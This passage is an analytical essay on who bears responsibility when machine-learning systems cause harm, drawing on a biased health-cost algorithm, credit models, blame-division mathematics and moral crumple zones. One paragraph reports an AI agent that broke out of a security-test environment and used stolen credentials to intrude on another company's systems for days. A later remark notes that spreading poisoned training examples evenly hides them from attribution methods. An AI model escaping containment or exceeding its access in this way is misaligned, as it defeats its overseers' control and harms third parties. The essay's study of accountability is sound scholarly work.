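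He puts the chance of a streak at 0.01 per cent. That is about right for five sixes (1 in 7,776), but five of any one number is six times as likely, at 1 in 1,296. Either way, the risk is small for someone who rolls five times. But a manufacturer who sells a million dice, each rolled five times, should expect about 770 harmful streaks, so some harm is practically certain.

Hilbert makes a similar calculation for ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who use it in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. Having published its estimate, OpenAI cannot later say it didn't know that such people were among its users, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

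The comparison also fits credit models, except that a model whose parameters are fixed gives the same application the same score every time, so the randomness comes from who applies.

For each layer, Hilbert then asks three questions that courts already ask.

- **Attribution.** Was the choice this party's own, and under what description was it intentional? A developer may have intended to predict default without intending to refuse people who had moved house.
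- **Causation.** Did the choice help to cause the harm, and was the harm foreseeable? If nobody planned the behaviour, Hilbert asks whether harm of that category was a characteristic risk of the activity and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it.
- **Apportionment.** How large is this party's share? Dividing the shares among several firms raises problems of its own, which the next section takes up.

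He grades the answers on a scale from criminal law. A person may have caused harm on purpose, known it would happen, consciously ignored the risk, or failed to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Hilbert cites an American health algorithm as an example of harm without malice. It is a good test of his theory because the researchers who studied it knew its objective and had its inputs and outputs, which outsiders seldom get. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems and insurers use to pick patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

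The researchers studied primary care patients enrolled in certain insurance contracts at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers then compared the scores with how ill the patients were, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

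Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

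The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

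They confirmed this by training three new models in the same way, changing only the label.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs among its top 3 per cent of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

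The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with a mixture of cost and health, keeping the rest of the model's design. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

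This is about as good as evidence for Hilbert's theory could be. Nobody had chosen the algorithm's parameters, and nobody needed to read them to identify the decision responsible for the bias. Changing that decision removed most of the bias. In Hilbert's scheme, the decision falls somewhere between layers 0 and 1, since a label is part of the data and also defines the goal, but the same manufacturer controlled both.

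The label caused harm only because American health care was already unequal. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) use this algorithm to argue that describing a model alone can fail to explain its outputs well. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to award exactly one A, and Mary gets it. The fact that she wrote "an original and thoughtful final" does not fully explain her grade, because her final also had to be the best in the class. Similarly, a Black patient just below the 97th percentile missed out because of how much the health system had spent on other people. No one in Hilbert's chain created the inequality in health care. A manufacturer can still be responsible for choosing a label that carried that inequality into decisions about care, provided that the manufacturer knew or should have known about the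 difference in spending.

### Who could have known

Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The manufacturer could also have checked for the bias, since it later found it in its own data. But cost was the usual label, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Cost also looked like a sensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money.

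The hospital could also have known, because it held the medical records that revealed the problem and its doctors saw the patients. But the doctors corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors do not deserve all the blame.

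Nothing in the study suggests that the manufacturer meant to disadvantage Black patients or knew it was doing so. That leaves the lowest grade on Hilbert's scale, failing to notice what it should have noticed, and philosophers disagree about when that is blameworthy. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) sets out two of the positions. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for ignorance only if it came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be to blame for ignorance that came from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. If the manufacturer's staff never wondered whether spending matched need, Zimmerman would probably excuse them, but Sher might blame them if the reason was that they cared little about who received treatment.

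Hilbert uses the legal phrase "should have known" but does not address this dispute. One can use his theory to identify the choice that caused the damage and the people who made it, but not to determine how much blame they deserve. The case was different for any company that kept using a cost label for this purpose after the study appeared, because the risk was public by then.

### Choosing a goal and intending its results

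Choosing an objective is different from intending everything a model does to achieve it. Hilbert answers this objection by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who called it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. But Anscombe was talking about means that a person takes. With the health algorithm, the disadvantage to Black patients was a side effect of predicting cost, not a means the manufacturer used to predict it.

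In another of Hilbert's cases, harm was a means to the goal. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent told to score well on a security test broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The campaign lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 known actions. Hilbert argues that when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal, whoever gave it that goal bears more responsibility for the goal.

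If the break-in was hard to foresee, the people who set the goal seem less to blame for it, not more. The case against them rests on other choices. They had deliberately switched off the safety classifiers to measure what the agent could do, and someone who removes a safeguard has a particular reason to expect trouble. It is also fair to ask why the campaign went on for days.

Hilbert doesn't need Anscombe's point, because his fifth step requires only a foreseeable category of harm. Despite the title of his article, how much responsibility people bear in his theory depends mostly on foresight. Their intentions help to show whom to question.

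### How wide a category is

Whether a harm was foreseeable then depends on how broadly it is described. Any lender can foresee that its model will turn away some people who would have repaid. If the harm is described that way, every wrongful refusal is foreseeable and lenders are responsible for all of them. If it is described as "refusals of people who moved house after a flood", hardly anyone could have foreseen it. Hilbert says that courts should assess the people responsible at "the appropriate level of generality", but he doesn't say how to find that level.

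His causation question partly answers this, because it includes whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A useful category has to be narrow enough that someone who thought of it in advance would have known what to check. "The algorithm will make mistakes" is too broad for that. But someone could have predicted before training began that the algorithm would underestimate the needs of people on whom the health system spends less, and would then have known to compare the health of people with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

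The flood case is less clear. A lender might have thought of the category "refusals based on events outside the applicant's control" and looked for inputs that could reflect such events. It would then have had to realise that frequent moves were one of them. Whether it should have looked that hard depends on how much the search would cost and how much a refusal harms people. A court applying Hilbert's test would consider these questions, but with hindsight there is nearly always some design that would have avoided the harm, so it must also ask what was reasonable at the time.

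### Surprises, and goals set by other models

Surprising behaviour is a bigger problem for the theory when the system is a language model. Hilbert replies that such behaviour comes from people's goals interacting with the training environment. He says a company that chooses a process with random outputs is still responsible, but for how it designed the odds rather than for the particular output.

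The first part of this reply is about causes, but the objection was about knowledge, and a person can cause an outcome without foreseeing it. The second part works for the die because its manufacturer knows the odds, which language model companies often don't. By Hilbert's own estimate, GPT-4 had about 1 followed by 640,000 zeros possible full-length prompts, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. A company in that position is more like a manufacturer who sells a die after rolling it a few thousand times, without knowing how many sides it has.

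Such a manufacturer may still be to blame, but for selling a product it didn't understand well enough. This charge is similar to the one against the manager who lets an unpredictable car onto public roads. How serious it is depends on how much testing the company did, what it told buyers, and how quickly it could withdraw the product. A lender has less excuse, because a credit model is much easier to test.

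The first step of the argument also faces a newer difficulty, because developers sometimes have one model produce the reward signal that trains another. Hilbert says this makes the chain longer without breaking it, because a person gave the supervising model its goal. He thinks the chain would break only if a system replaced its ultimate goal with one not derived from any human input, and that no existing system can do so. He adds that such a system would no longer be machine learning as people now understand it.

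With that addition, the first step risks becoming true by definition. It is also a weak claim, since a goal can derive from a human instruction without resembling anything the person had in mind. For example, a lender might ask a language model to design a training reward that will make its credit model more profitable. The language model might then write a formula that penalises lending to people who often phone customer service, because they cost money to serve, even though the lender never thought about phone calls.

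Hilbert is right that the lender can't use the language model to avoid responsibility. The lender decided to use the formula, which was written down, so someone could have read it first. If the reward came from another neural network instead, as it often does when developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers, reading the network would help much less, and the lender would have to test its outputs. In both cases, the people involved have approved an objective they did not write. They can still answer for that choice, but their approval doesn't show that they understood the objective.

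### Responsibility without fault

None of Hilbert's grades applies when everybody took reasonable care. Goetze offers an approach to responsibility that does not depend on finding fault. In Goetze's example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help to clean up. If they merely told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

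Goetze calls the relation behind this vicarious responsibility "moral entanglement". It exists when the boundary between a person's agency and the behaviour of someone or something else is unclear. Strong entanglements create obligations, while weak ones only give people some reason to act. An entanglement's strength depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity, so a parent usually owes more for a child's wrongdoing than a citizen does for their country's.

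Goetze argues that developers are entangled with their models because they choose the training data and the reward function and decide when training is complete. They are also usually in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. When a system hurts someone, they should therefore apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation if possible, and change the system or their way of working, even if they are not to blame.

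On this account, the manufacturer of the health algorithm owed patients an explanation and a repair even if its choice of label was reasonable at the time. It began the repair by working with the researchers on a new label. A weakness of the account is that if identity determines how much people owe, an engineer who thinks of the work as just a job seems to owe less than a dedicated colleague who did the same work. Most engineers also can't compensate anyone or withdraw a product, so in practice the company has to do it.

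Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* avoids the problem of identity. It holds people answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did all that the duty required. The main example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Showing that he drove carefully protects him from blame, but he still owes the family an acknowledgement, an account of the care he took, and perhaps an apology. The account can be short and need not be technical.

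Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason to do something does not disappear when someone fails to do it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. Likewise, after an accident, a driver who had a duty to guard against hitting people has a reason to do the next best thing.

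Like Hilbert, Kiener relies on a type of harm that someone had to guard against, so the same question arises about how broadly to describe it. But a broad description has milder consequences here. If lenders must guard against turning away sound borrowers in general, they will owe explanations to many people whom they treated with reasonable care. Giving those explanations is a modest burden, while punishing a lender's staff for every such refusal would be far harsher.

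In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) imagine military robots that choose their own goals and feel nothing, so that nobody can justly blame the humans involved or usefully punish the robots. They propose that, before anyone uses the robots, a person of high enough rank publicly accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, an arrangement they call a "blank check". Accepting this responsibility would be one of the duties of a prestigious office. Champagne and Tonkens admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair.

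Consent can create duties. An officer or a bank executive can promise to explain what went wrong, see that victims receive compensation, and resign if things go badly enough. Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility may itself be a "normative power", an ability to change one's duties by declaring that one does so, as people do when they promise.

Blame is a response to something a person did wrong, so an executive who took every precaution does not become guilty by signing a form. People can blame a careless executive for being careless whether or not the executive signed. Signing in advance is also a doubtful basis for punishment, since nobody can tell the signatory what they are agreeing to be punished for.

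The lender chose to replace decisions about individual applicants with a model and expects to profit from it, while the applicants had no say. That is a good reason for the lender to explain refusals and put right the wrongful ones, even if no one was careless and the lender never agreed in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the model did. To justify punishing somebody, a court or supervisor would need to find more, such as an employee who saw the model rejecting creditworthy applicants and left it running.

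## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

A lender may owe a refused applicant an explanation even though it did not build the model. The lender may have bought data from one company and a partly trained model from another, hired a third to adapt the model, and told an employee to check the results. If the system turns away people who would have repaid, each contributor can truthfully say that the outcome also depended on the others' work. Dividing responsibility was difficult before machine learning, but machine learning makes it harder in some ways.

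### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computer systems. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited the list in 2022 to see what machine learning had changed.

One barrier to accountability, which Nissenbaum called "many hands", arises when many people contribute to a harm and those who acted just before it did not make the decisions behind it. Companies spread decisions among their staff, different groups of engineers write different parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail. Machine learning adds more stages, from defining the problem and choosing the data to training, testing and monitoring. Different people often run different stages, and they repeat stages until the results are good enough. Developers also build on pre-trained models that other companies release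 for general use, so a lender that adapts one inherits decisions that many other people made in building it. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm back through these decisions as a solvable technical problem.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because every useful model makes some errors and engineers distrust one that scores 100 per cent on its tests. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If it misses a tumour, its developers can say that they expected some misses. If its accuracy later falls well below 94 per cent, they can call that a bug, even if the cause was careless testing. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and the detector's accuracy should have been monitored after that.

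People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Describing a system as intelligent encourages this, and machine learning lets people blame mathematics or chance as well. Northpointe, the company behind a risk score used in American courts, answered a charge of racial bias by arguing that different measures of fairness are incompatible, but someone still has to choose which measure matters most. As for chance, just changing the order of the training records can change how well a model detects tumours. Engineers can blame a missed tumour on bad luck, but they decide how many training runs to compare before releasing a model.

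Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is "ownership without liability". Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products do. Cooper and colleagues add that AI suppliers cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. They also say that some manufacturers blame the user, and give as an example Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

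These barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists have come to expect developers to look for discrimination by their models and reduce it, rather than write it off as an unavoidable statistical error, so "the data were biased" is a poorer excuse than it used to be.

### One credit model and five contributors

A credit model might wrongly refuse many seasonal workers, who earn most of their income in a few months of the year. The table shows how each of five contributors could have helped cause this error. The records in the last column follow a list in *LAAF*, except the data supplier's, which that list does not cover.

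| Contributor | What it did | Its defence | Record a forum could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold payment histories in which a month without wages looks the same as a month with missing records | The buyer never asked about gaps | Description of the data and their known faults |
| Base-model developer | Trained a general model of customers' transactions on these histories | It never recommended the model for credit decisions | Model card (a summary of the model's uses and limits), test reports |
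| Fine-tuner | Adapted the model to predict default, using borrowers from a city with few seasonal workers | The lender chose the borrowers | Records of the extra training |
| Lender | Set the cut-off for refusals and tested only overall accuracy | Its suppliers vouched for the model | Policies, division of roles, audit trail |
| Loan officer | Confirmed refusals after seeing only a score | The lender provided no other information | Review records and signatures |

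All five defences could be true. The supplier may not have known anyone would use its data for lending, and the officer may not have known the data had gaps. But each contributor made a choice they can explain, and a supervisor with all five sets of records could work out roughly what happened.

The applicant can't do this, and shouldn't have to. Applicants deal only with the lender, which chose its suppliers and could have made access to their records a condition of buying. *LAAF* observes that no single contributor has a complete view of how such a system behaves, which is a good reason to require one of them to assemble that view. The lender is in the best position to do it. If it buys a model from a company that will not share any records, it has chosen to be unable to explain its own decisions. The five can settle separately, among themselves or in court, how to divide the cost of putting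 things right.

Suppliers have an interest in avoiding responsibility. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI systems with earlier technological disasters and lists providers' disclaimers of responsibility for later harms among the lessons the industry has failed to learn. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage separately, since an audit of the finished product may reveal a fault without revealing its source. In this example, a simple check of the payment histories would have found the gaps before anyone trained a model on them.

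It can also be unclear whom the contributors should answer to. The faulty model raises the risk of refusal for every seasonal worker who applies, but it refuses only some of them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the contributors owe an account to the whole group or to the individuals harmed. Both seem to have a claim, though to different things. A refused worker can ask for a new decision, while a supervisor acting for the group can ask why the lender never compared its error rates for people with steady and irregular incomes.

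### Why causal shares do not add up

A small example shows why engineers might measure how much each contributor added to the harm and still not know how to divide responsibility for it.

Suppose two contractors each run one extra round of training on a finished model. Engineers then test all four possible versions and count the harmful outputs.

| Version of the model | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
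| Neither round | 2% |
| First contractor's round only | 3% |
| Second contractor's round only | 3% |
| Both rounds | 10% |

The two rounds together raise the rate by 8 percentage points. Removing either contractor's round from the final model lowers the rate from 10 to 3 per cent, so each round seems to account for 7 points, but that adds up to 14 points rather than 8. Adding either round alone to the original model raises the rate by just 1 point, which accounts for only 2 of the 8 points. The other 6 come from the combination of the two rounds.

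One solution is to average over the possible orders. If the first contractor's round goes first, it adds 1 point and the second contractor's adds 7. In the reverse order, the numbers swap. Each contractor's average is 4 points, and the two averages add up to 8. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and one method for explaining individual decisions uses the same idea to divide a score among a model's inputs.

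*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways of dividing blame among agents that act together. It shows that measuring each agent's effect separately can blame a group for more than the total loss. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each possible group and never falls when those additions grow. But under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame after improving its own conduct, even if the others act as before. The paper proposes a method that avoids this but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

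Another possible condition is that no agent or group should get more blame than the loss it could have prevented by acting alone. Each contractor could have prevented 7 points, so this condition allows any split from 7 and 1 to 1 and 7, and choosing among them requires some other criterion.

Small changes to the numbers produce the opposite problem. If either round alone raises the rate to 10 per cent, and doing both raises it no further, then removing one round makes no difference. Each contractor can correctly say that the harm would have happened anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed to it.

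The division into 4 and 4 also ignores how the contractors behaved. The first may have warned in writing that nobody should train the model further without new safety tests, and the second may have thrown the letter away, but the four percentages and the Shapley values would be the same. Equal shares are a convention that may be sensible for splitting a bill when nothing else distinguishes the contractors, but they are not evidence of who was at fault.

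### Tracing behaviour to a stage of training

In practice, engineers rarely have all four percentages, because they would need to train the model again without each stage. For a large model that can be extremely expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, estimate the effect of a stage from the records of a single training run. They call the problem "accountability attribution" and define a stage's effect by asking how the model would have behaved if that stage had never happened:

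effect of stage S on case x = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

θ stands for the final parameters, and "θ without S" stands for the parameters that training would have reached by skipping every step in S and carrying out the others as usual. The function γ measures performance on the case, for example by the log probability the model assigns to the right answer. A positive effect means that the stage improved performance on the case.

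The estimate has three parts.

1. For each training step in the stage, take the change that the step made to the parameters and to the momentum, a running record of recent changes that the training procedure uses to choose its next one.
2. Carry that change forward through all the later steps. Each of them enlarges, shrinks or redirects it, depending on how sharply the loss curves at that point.
3. Use the slope of γ to calculate how much the resulting difference in the final parameters affects performance on the case. Then add up the results for every step in the stage.

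Only the last part depends on the case, so a developer can do most of the work once and reuse it for each new complaint.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error, under certain assumptions about how smooth the loss is and how stable training is:

error ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛT)

D is the total size of the immediate changes the stage made, η is the largest learning rate, Λ describes how strongly training magnifies small differences, and T is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. L is a constant that depends on the shape of the loss and of γ. The exponential factor matters most. If ηΛ is 0.001, it is about 7 for a stage that began 1,000 steps before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that began 5,000 steps before the end. The guarantee is therefore weakest for early stages, where a base-model developer does its work.

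To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained models with one stage left out and compared the actual change in performance with the predicted one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation averaged 0.95 over five tests, though an older method they adapted for comparison reached 0.94. They then trained models in three stages on harder data.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
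|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (online comments, some of them toxic) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The estimates for faces improve at later stages, which fits the theory well, but the X-ray results do not fit, because the last stage was the hardest to judge. Both sets of results can be right because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so estimates for late stages may still be unreliable. A correlation of 0.55 is also too low to settle a dispute between two companies, since it leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained.

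The method could still show an auditor which stages of training to examine. In the CivilComments dataset, comments that mention race, gender or religion are more likely to be labeled toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages, identified the three that most encouraged this shortcut, and trained again without them. The new model relied on the shortcut less. A lender might use the same approach to find out when in training its model learned to treat irregular wages as a warning sign.

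The method requires the parameters, settings and momentum from throughout training, and a lender that buys a base model will usually have none of these. Nobody has shown that the method works on very large models. The second part of the estimate uses a table with two rows and two columns for every parameter. For a network the size of Nubank's, the full table would have more than 400,000 trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The method also found deliberately corrupted training examples less easily when they were spread evenly through the data than when they were concentrated in a few places, so someone could make them harder to find by spreading them out.

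Because the method adds up the effects of individual steps, it can't account for the overlap between the two contractors' effects. If it correctly estimated 7 points for each, it would estimate 14 for both together, when the true figure is 8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may fail when such interactions are large.

The other problem is the choice of comparison. Without the base-model developer's stage there would be no usable model, so removing it is little evidence of whether the developer did the work well. A court or supervisor would want to know what would have happened if the developer had marked the missing months correctly. Finding out requires training on corrected data, and skipping the faulty data is only a rough substitute. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a tool for auditing and diagnosis, which is a better description than "accountability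 attribution". The method can help a forum decide which developer to question, but not whether that developer's answers are good enough.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

The last contributor to a decision is usually the easiest to find. When a loan is refused, for example, the loan officer's name is on the refusal. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people in this position can take the blame for systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

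One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending water to cool the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also decided not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing problems for weeks. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

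The operators made serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it, but objects that the control room's designers and the plant's managers had at least as much influence over what happened and received much less of the blame. The case of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 may be similar. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter, although other people had designed a system that depended on somebody watching it and intervening at the last moment.

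*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar risk in hospitals. If a chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take, the blame may fall on the nurse whose job has become checking its suggestions. Elish's study of aviation helps explain why. Regulators certify autopilots but not how pilots and autopilots work together. If a plane crashes while the autopilot is working as certified, the pilot seems to be the only part that can have failed. A lender could reason the same way about a model that has passed all its tests.

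The lawsuit against UnitedHealth depends partly on this question, since the company says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, the court may want to know what information those reviewers had, how long they spent on each case, and what happened to those who often disagreed with the tool. Killoran and Park argue that when people blame an AI system, others should treat the complaint as a clue to what went wrong, even though the system can't be responsible. Complaints such as "I couldn't change what it decided" suggest that authority has moved from staff to the software. If loan officers say this repeatedly, their signatures are poor evidence that anyone reviewed the refusals.

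### Whom people blame, and what reviewers catch

Experiments suggest that working with AI can increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people across four studies read about a bank's lending team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the person between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system.

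Even when participants imagined being the employee, they held themselves more responsible if their partner was an AI system. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. According to Nyilasy and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that people think an AI system has less freedom to act than a human colleague, so they expect the person working with it to have used their own freedom. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

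Participants were right to doubt that a model can bear responsibility. But a story about a team of two draws attention away from everyone else, including the manager who chose the model and the company that built it. Customers with real complaints often overlook contributors in the same way, because they have met the loan officer but never heard of the person who fine-tuned the model.

An earlier study, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), ran two experiments, each with 200 people, using real bail cases from Florida. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same advice or decision. This need not conflict with the findings of Nyilasy and colleagues, who looked at how a person's share changes with the partner, because Lima and colleagues compared an AI system with a person doing the same job. People may blame the software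 and still think that the employee working with it should have stopped it. In the bail study, participants also gave humans more of the forward-looking duties, such as making sure that the court respects a defendant's rights.

An employee who reviews a system's decisions may not be able to stop its errors. Doctors who used a health algorithm that predicted cost corrected little of its bias, although they were experts and had met the patients. They presumably didn't know that the scores were biased. One case can't establish how reviewers perform in general, but it shows that expert review can miss a systematic error.

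A reviewer who sees cases one at a time will have difficulty noticing such an error, because each refusal of a seasonal worker may look reasonable and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. An officer who has to check 200 refusals in an eight-hour day also has less than two and a half minutes for each.

*LAAF*, which reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models, found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying which person should review a decision, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. It also found no shared way of measuring whether oversight works. Counting how often a lender's officers overturn the model can mislead. Suppose officers review 1,000 refusals, 80 of which are wrong, and overturn 50 more or less at random. They will look conscientious, but only about 4 of the 50 reversals will correct a mistake.

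It would be better to plant test applications with known faults, such as missing records that look like missing wages, and count how many the officers catch. If they catch few, the lender can't rely on them as a safeguard. If they catch most and have the power to reverse a refusal, it becomes fairer to hold an officer responsible for approving an obviously faulty refusal without reading it.

### A theorem about feedback loops

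Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems no division of responsibility can succeed, however good the evidence. They model groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another, and give each member a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. In their model, a legitimate division must satisfy four axioms.

- **Attributability.** A member can have a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
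- **Foreseeability.** Its share can't be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what it did and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents that take part in feedback loops with humans, and n the number of members in the smallest such loop. The theorem states that if A is greater than 1 − 1/n, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms.

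The proof starts with outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, nobody else can have a share of responsibility for these outcomes. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the agents' autonomy limits every member's foresight to 1 − A. By foreseeability, the n members' shares then total at most n(1 − A). If A is above the threshold, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

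For a loop of three, the threshold for A is about 0.67. In an invented example of a trading firm, A is 0.621, so the shares can add up to as much as 1.137, which is enough to cover all of the responsibility. If A rises to 0.7, the maximum is 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that more audits or transparency can't solve this unless they make the agents less autonomous. They checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems but have not measured autonomy in any real organisation.

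The theorem does not apply to most credit models because they have no feedback loop. A frozen model produces a score, an officer acts on it, and nothing the officer does changes the model. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such systems always allow a legitimate division of responsibility, however autonomous they are.

The axioms themselves don't support that reassurance. In the lending example, the lender's tests showed that its model would refuse 800 out of 10,000 borrowers who had repaid. The lender, the developer and the loan officer all know this, so each can foresee a wrongful refusal with a probability of 0.08. By the foreseeability axiom, each can have a share of at most 0.08, and the three together can have at most 0.24. Completeness therefore fails even when no loop or autonomous agent is involved. The proof that a legitimate division exists assumes that the contributors' probabilities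 add up to at least 1, which the axioms don't guarantee.

The foreseeability axiom is the main source of the problem. Under it, someone who knowingly takes a 1 per cent risk of killing a stranger, acting alone, would bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility if the stranger died. This limit makes little sense when there is nobody else to share the responsibility, although the size of a risk does affect how reckless it was to take it.

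The limit on foresight is doubtful too. If A is 1, the limit requires every member of the loop to give the outcome a probability of zero. But people can know how often a machine causes harm without being able to predict any particular action, as the earlier example of medicines shows. The limit used in the theorem leaves out this background frequency, although an inequality in the paper's appendix includes it.

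In a real company, people outside the loop can affect what happens inside it. Executives approve the system, engineers connect its parts, and somebody can usually switch it off. The proof treats the behaviour of the loop's members as fixed, so none of these people count as having affected the outcome, while the AI agents can receive shares of responsibility. A supervisor investigating the trading firm, however, would probably start with the executives.

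Completeness requires shares of compensation to add up, because a victim should not be compensated twice for the same harm, but the duty to give an account is not divided this way. If the fine-tuner has to explain its choice of borrowers, the lender still has to explain why it tested only overall accuracy, and a full answer from one does not reduce what the other must explain.

Tibebu and Shemtaga are more convincing when they point out that separate causal effects, which added up for the two contractors, do not add up when there is feedback. They advise organisations not to let AI agents adapt to human reviewers while a decision is still in progress. A lender has a slower version of the same problem if it retrains its model on its officers' decisions while the officers are getting used to the model's scores. If the officers overturn fewer refusals over time, the model may have improved,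 or the officers may have stopped checking. Keeping the model fixed for a few months and giving the officers test cases during that time would help the lender tell the difference.

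## Blame, compensation and proof when a model is opaque

Someone who sues a lender or a developer usually wants money, and a court can often award it without deciding who behaved badly. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to pay compensation. Many writers on AI treat these as one question, but the paper argues that they require different information and that neither answer follows from the other.

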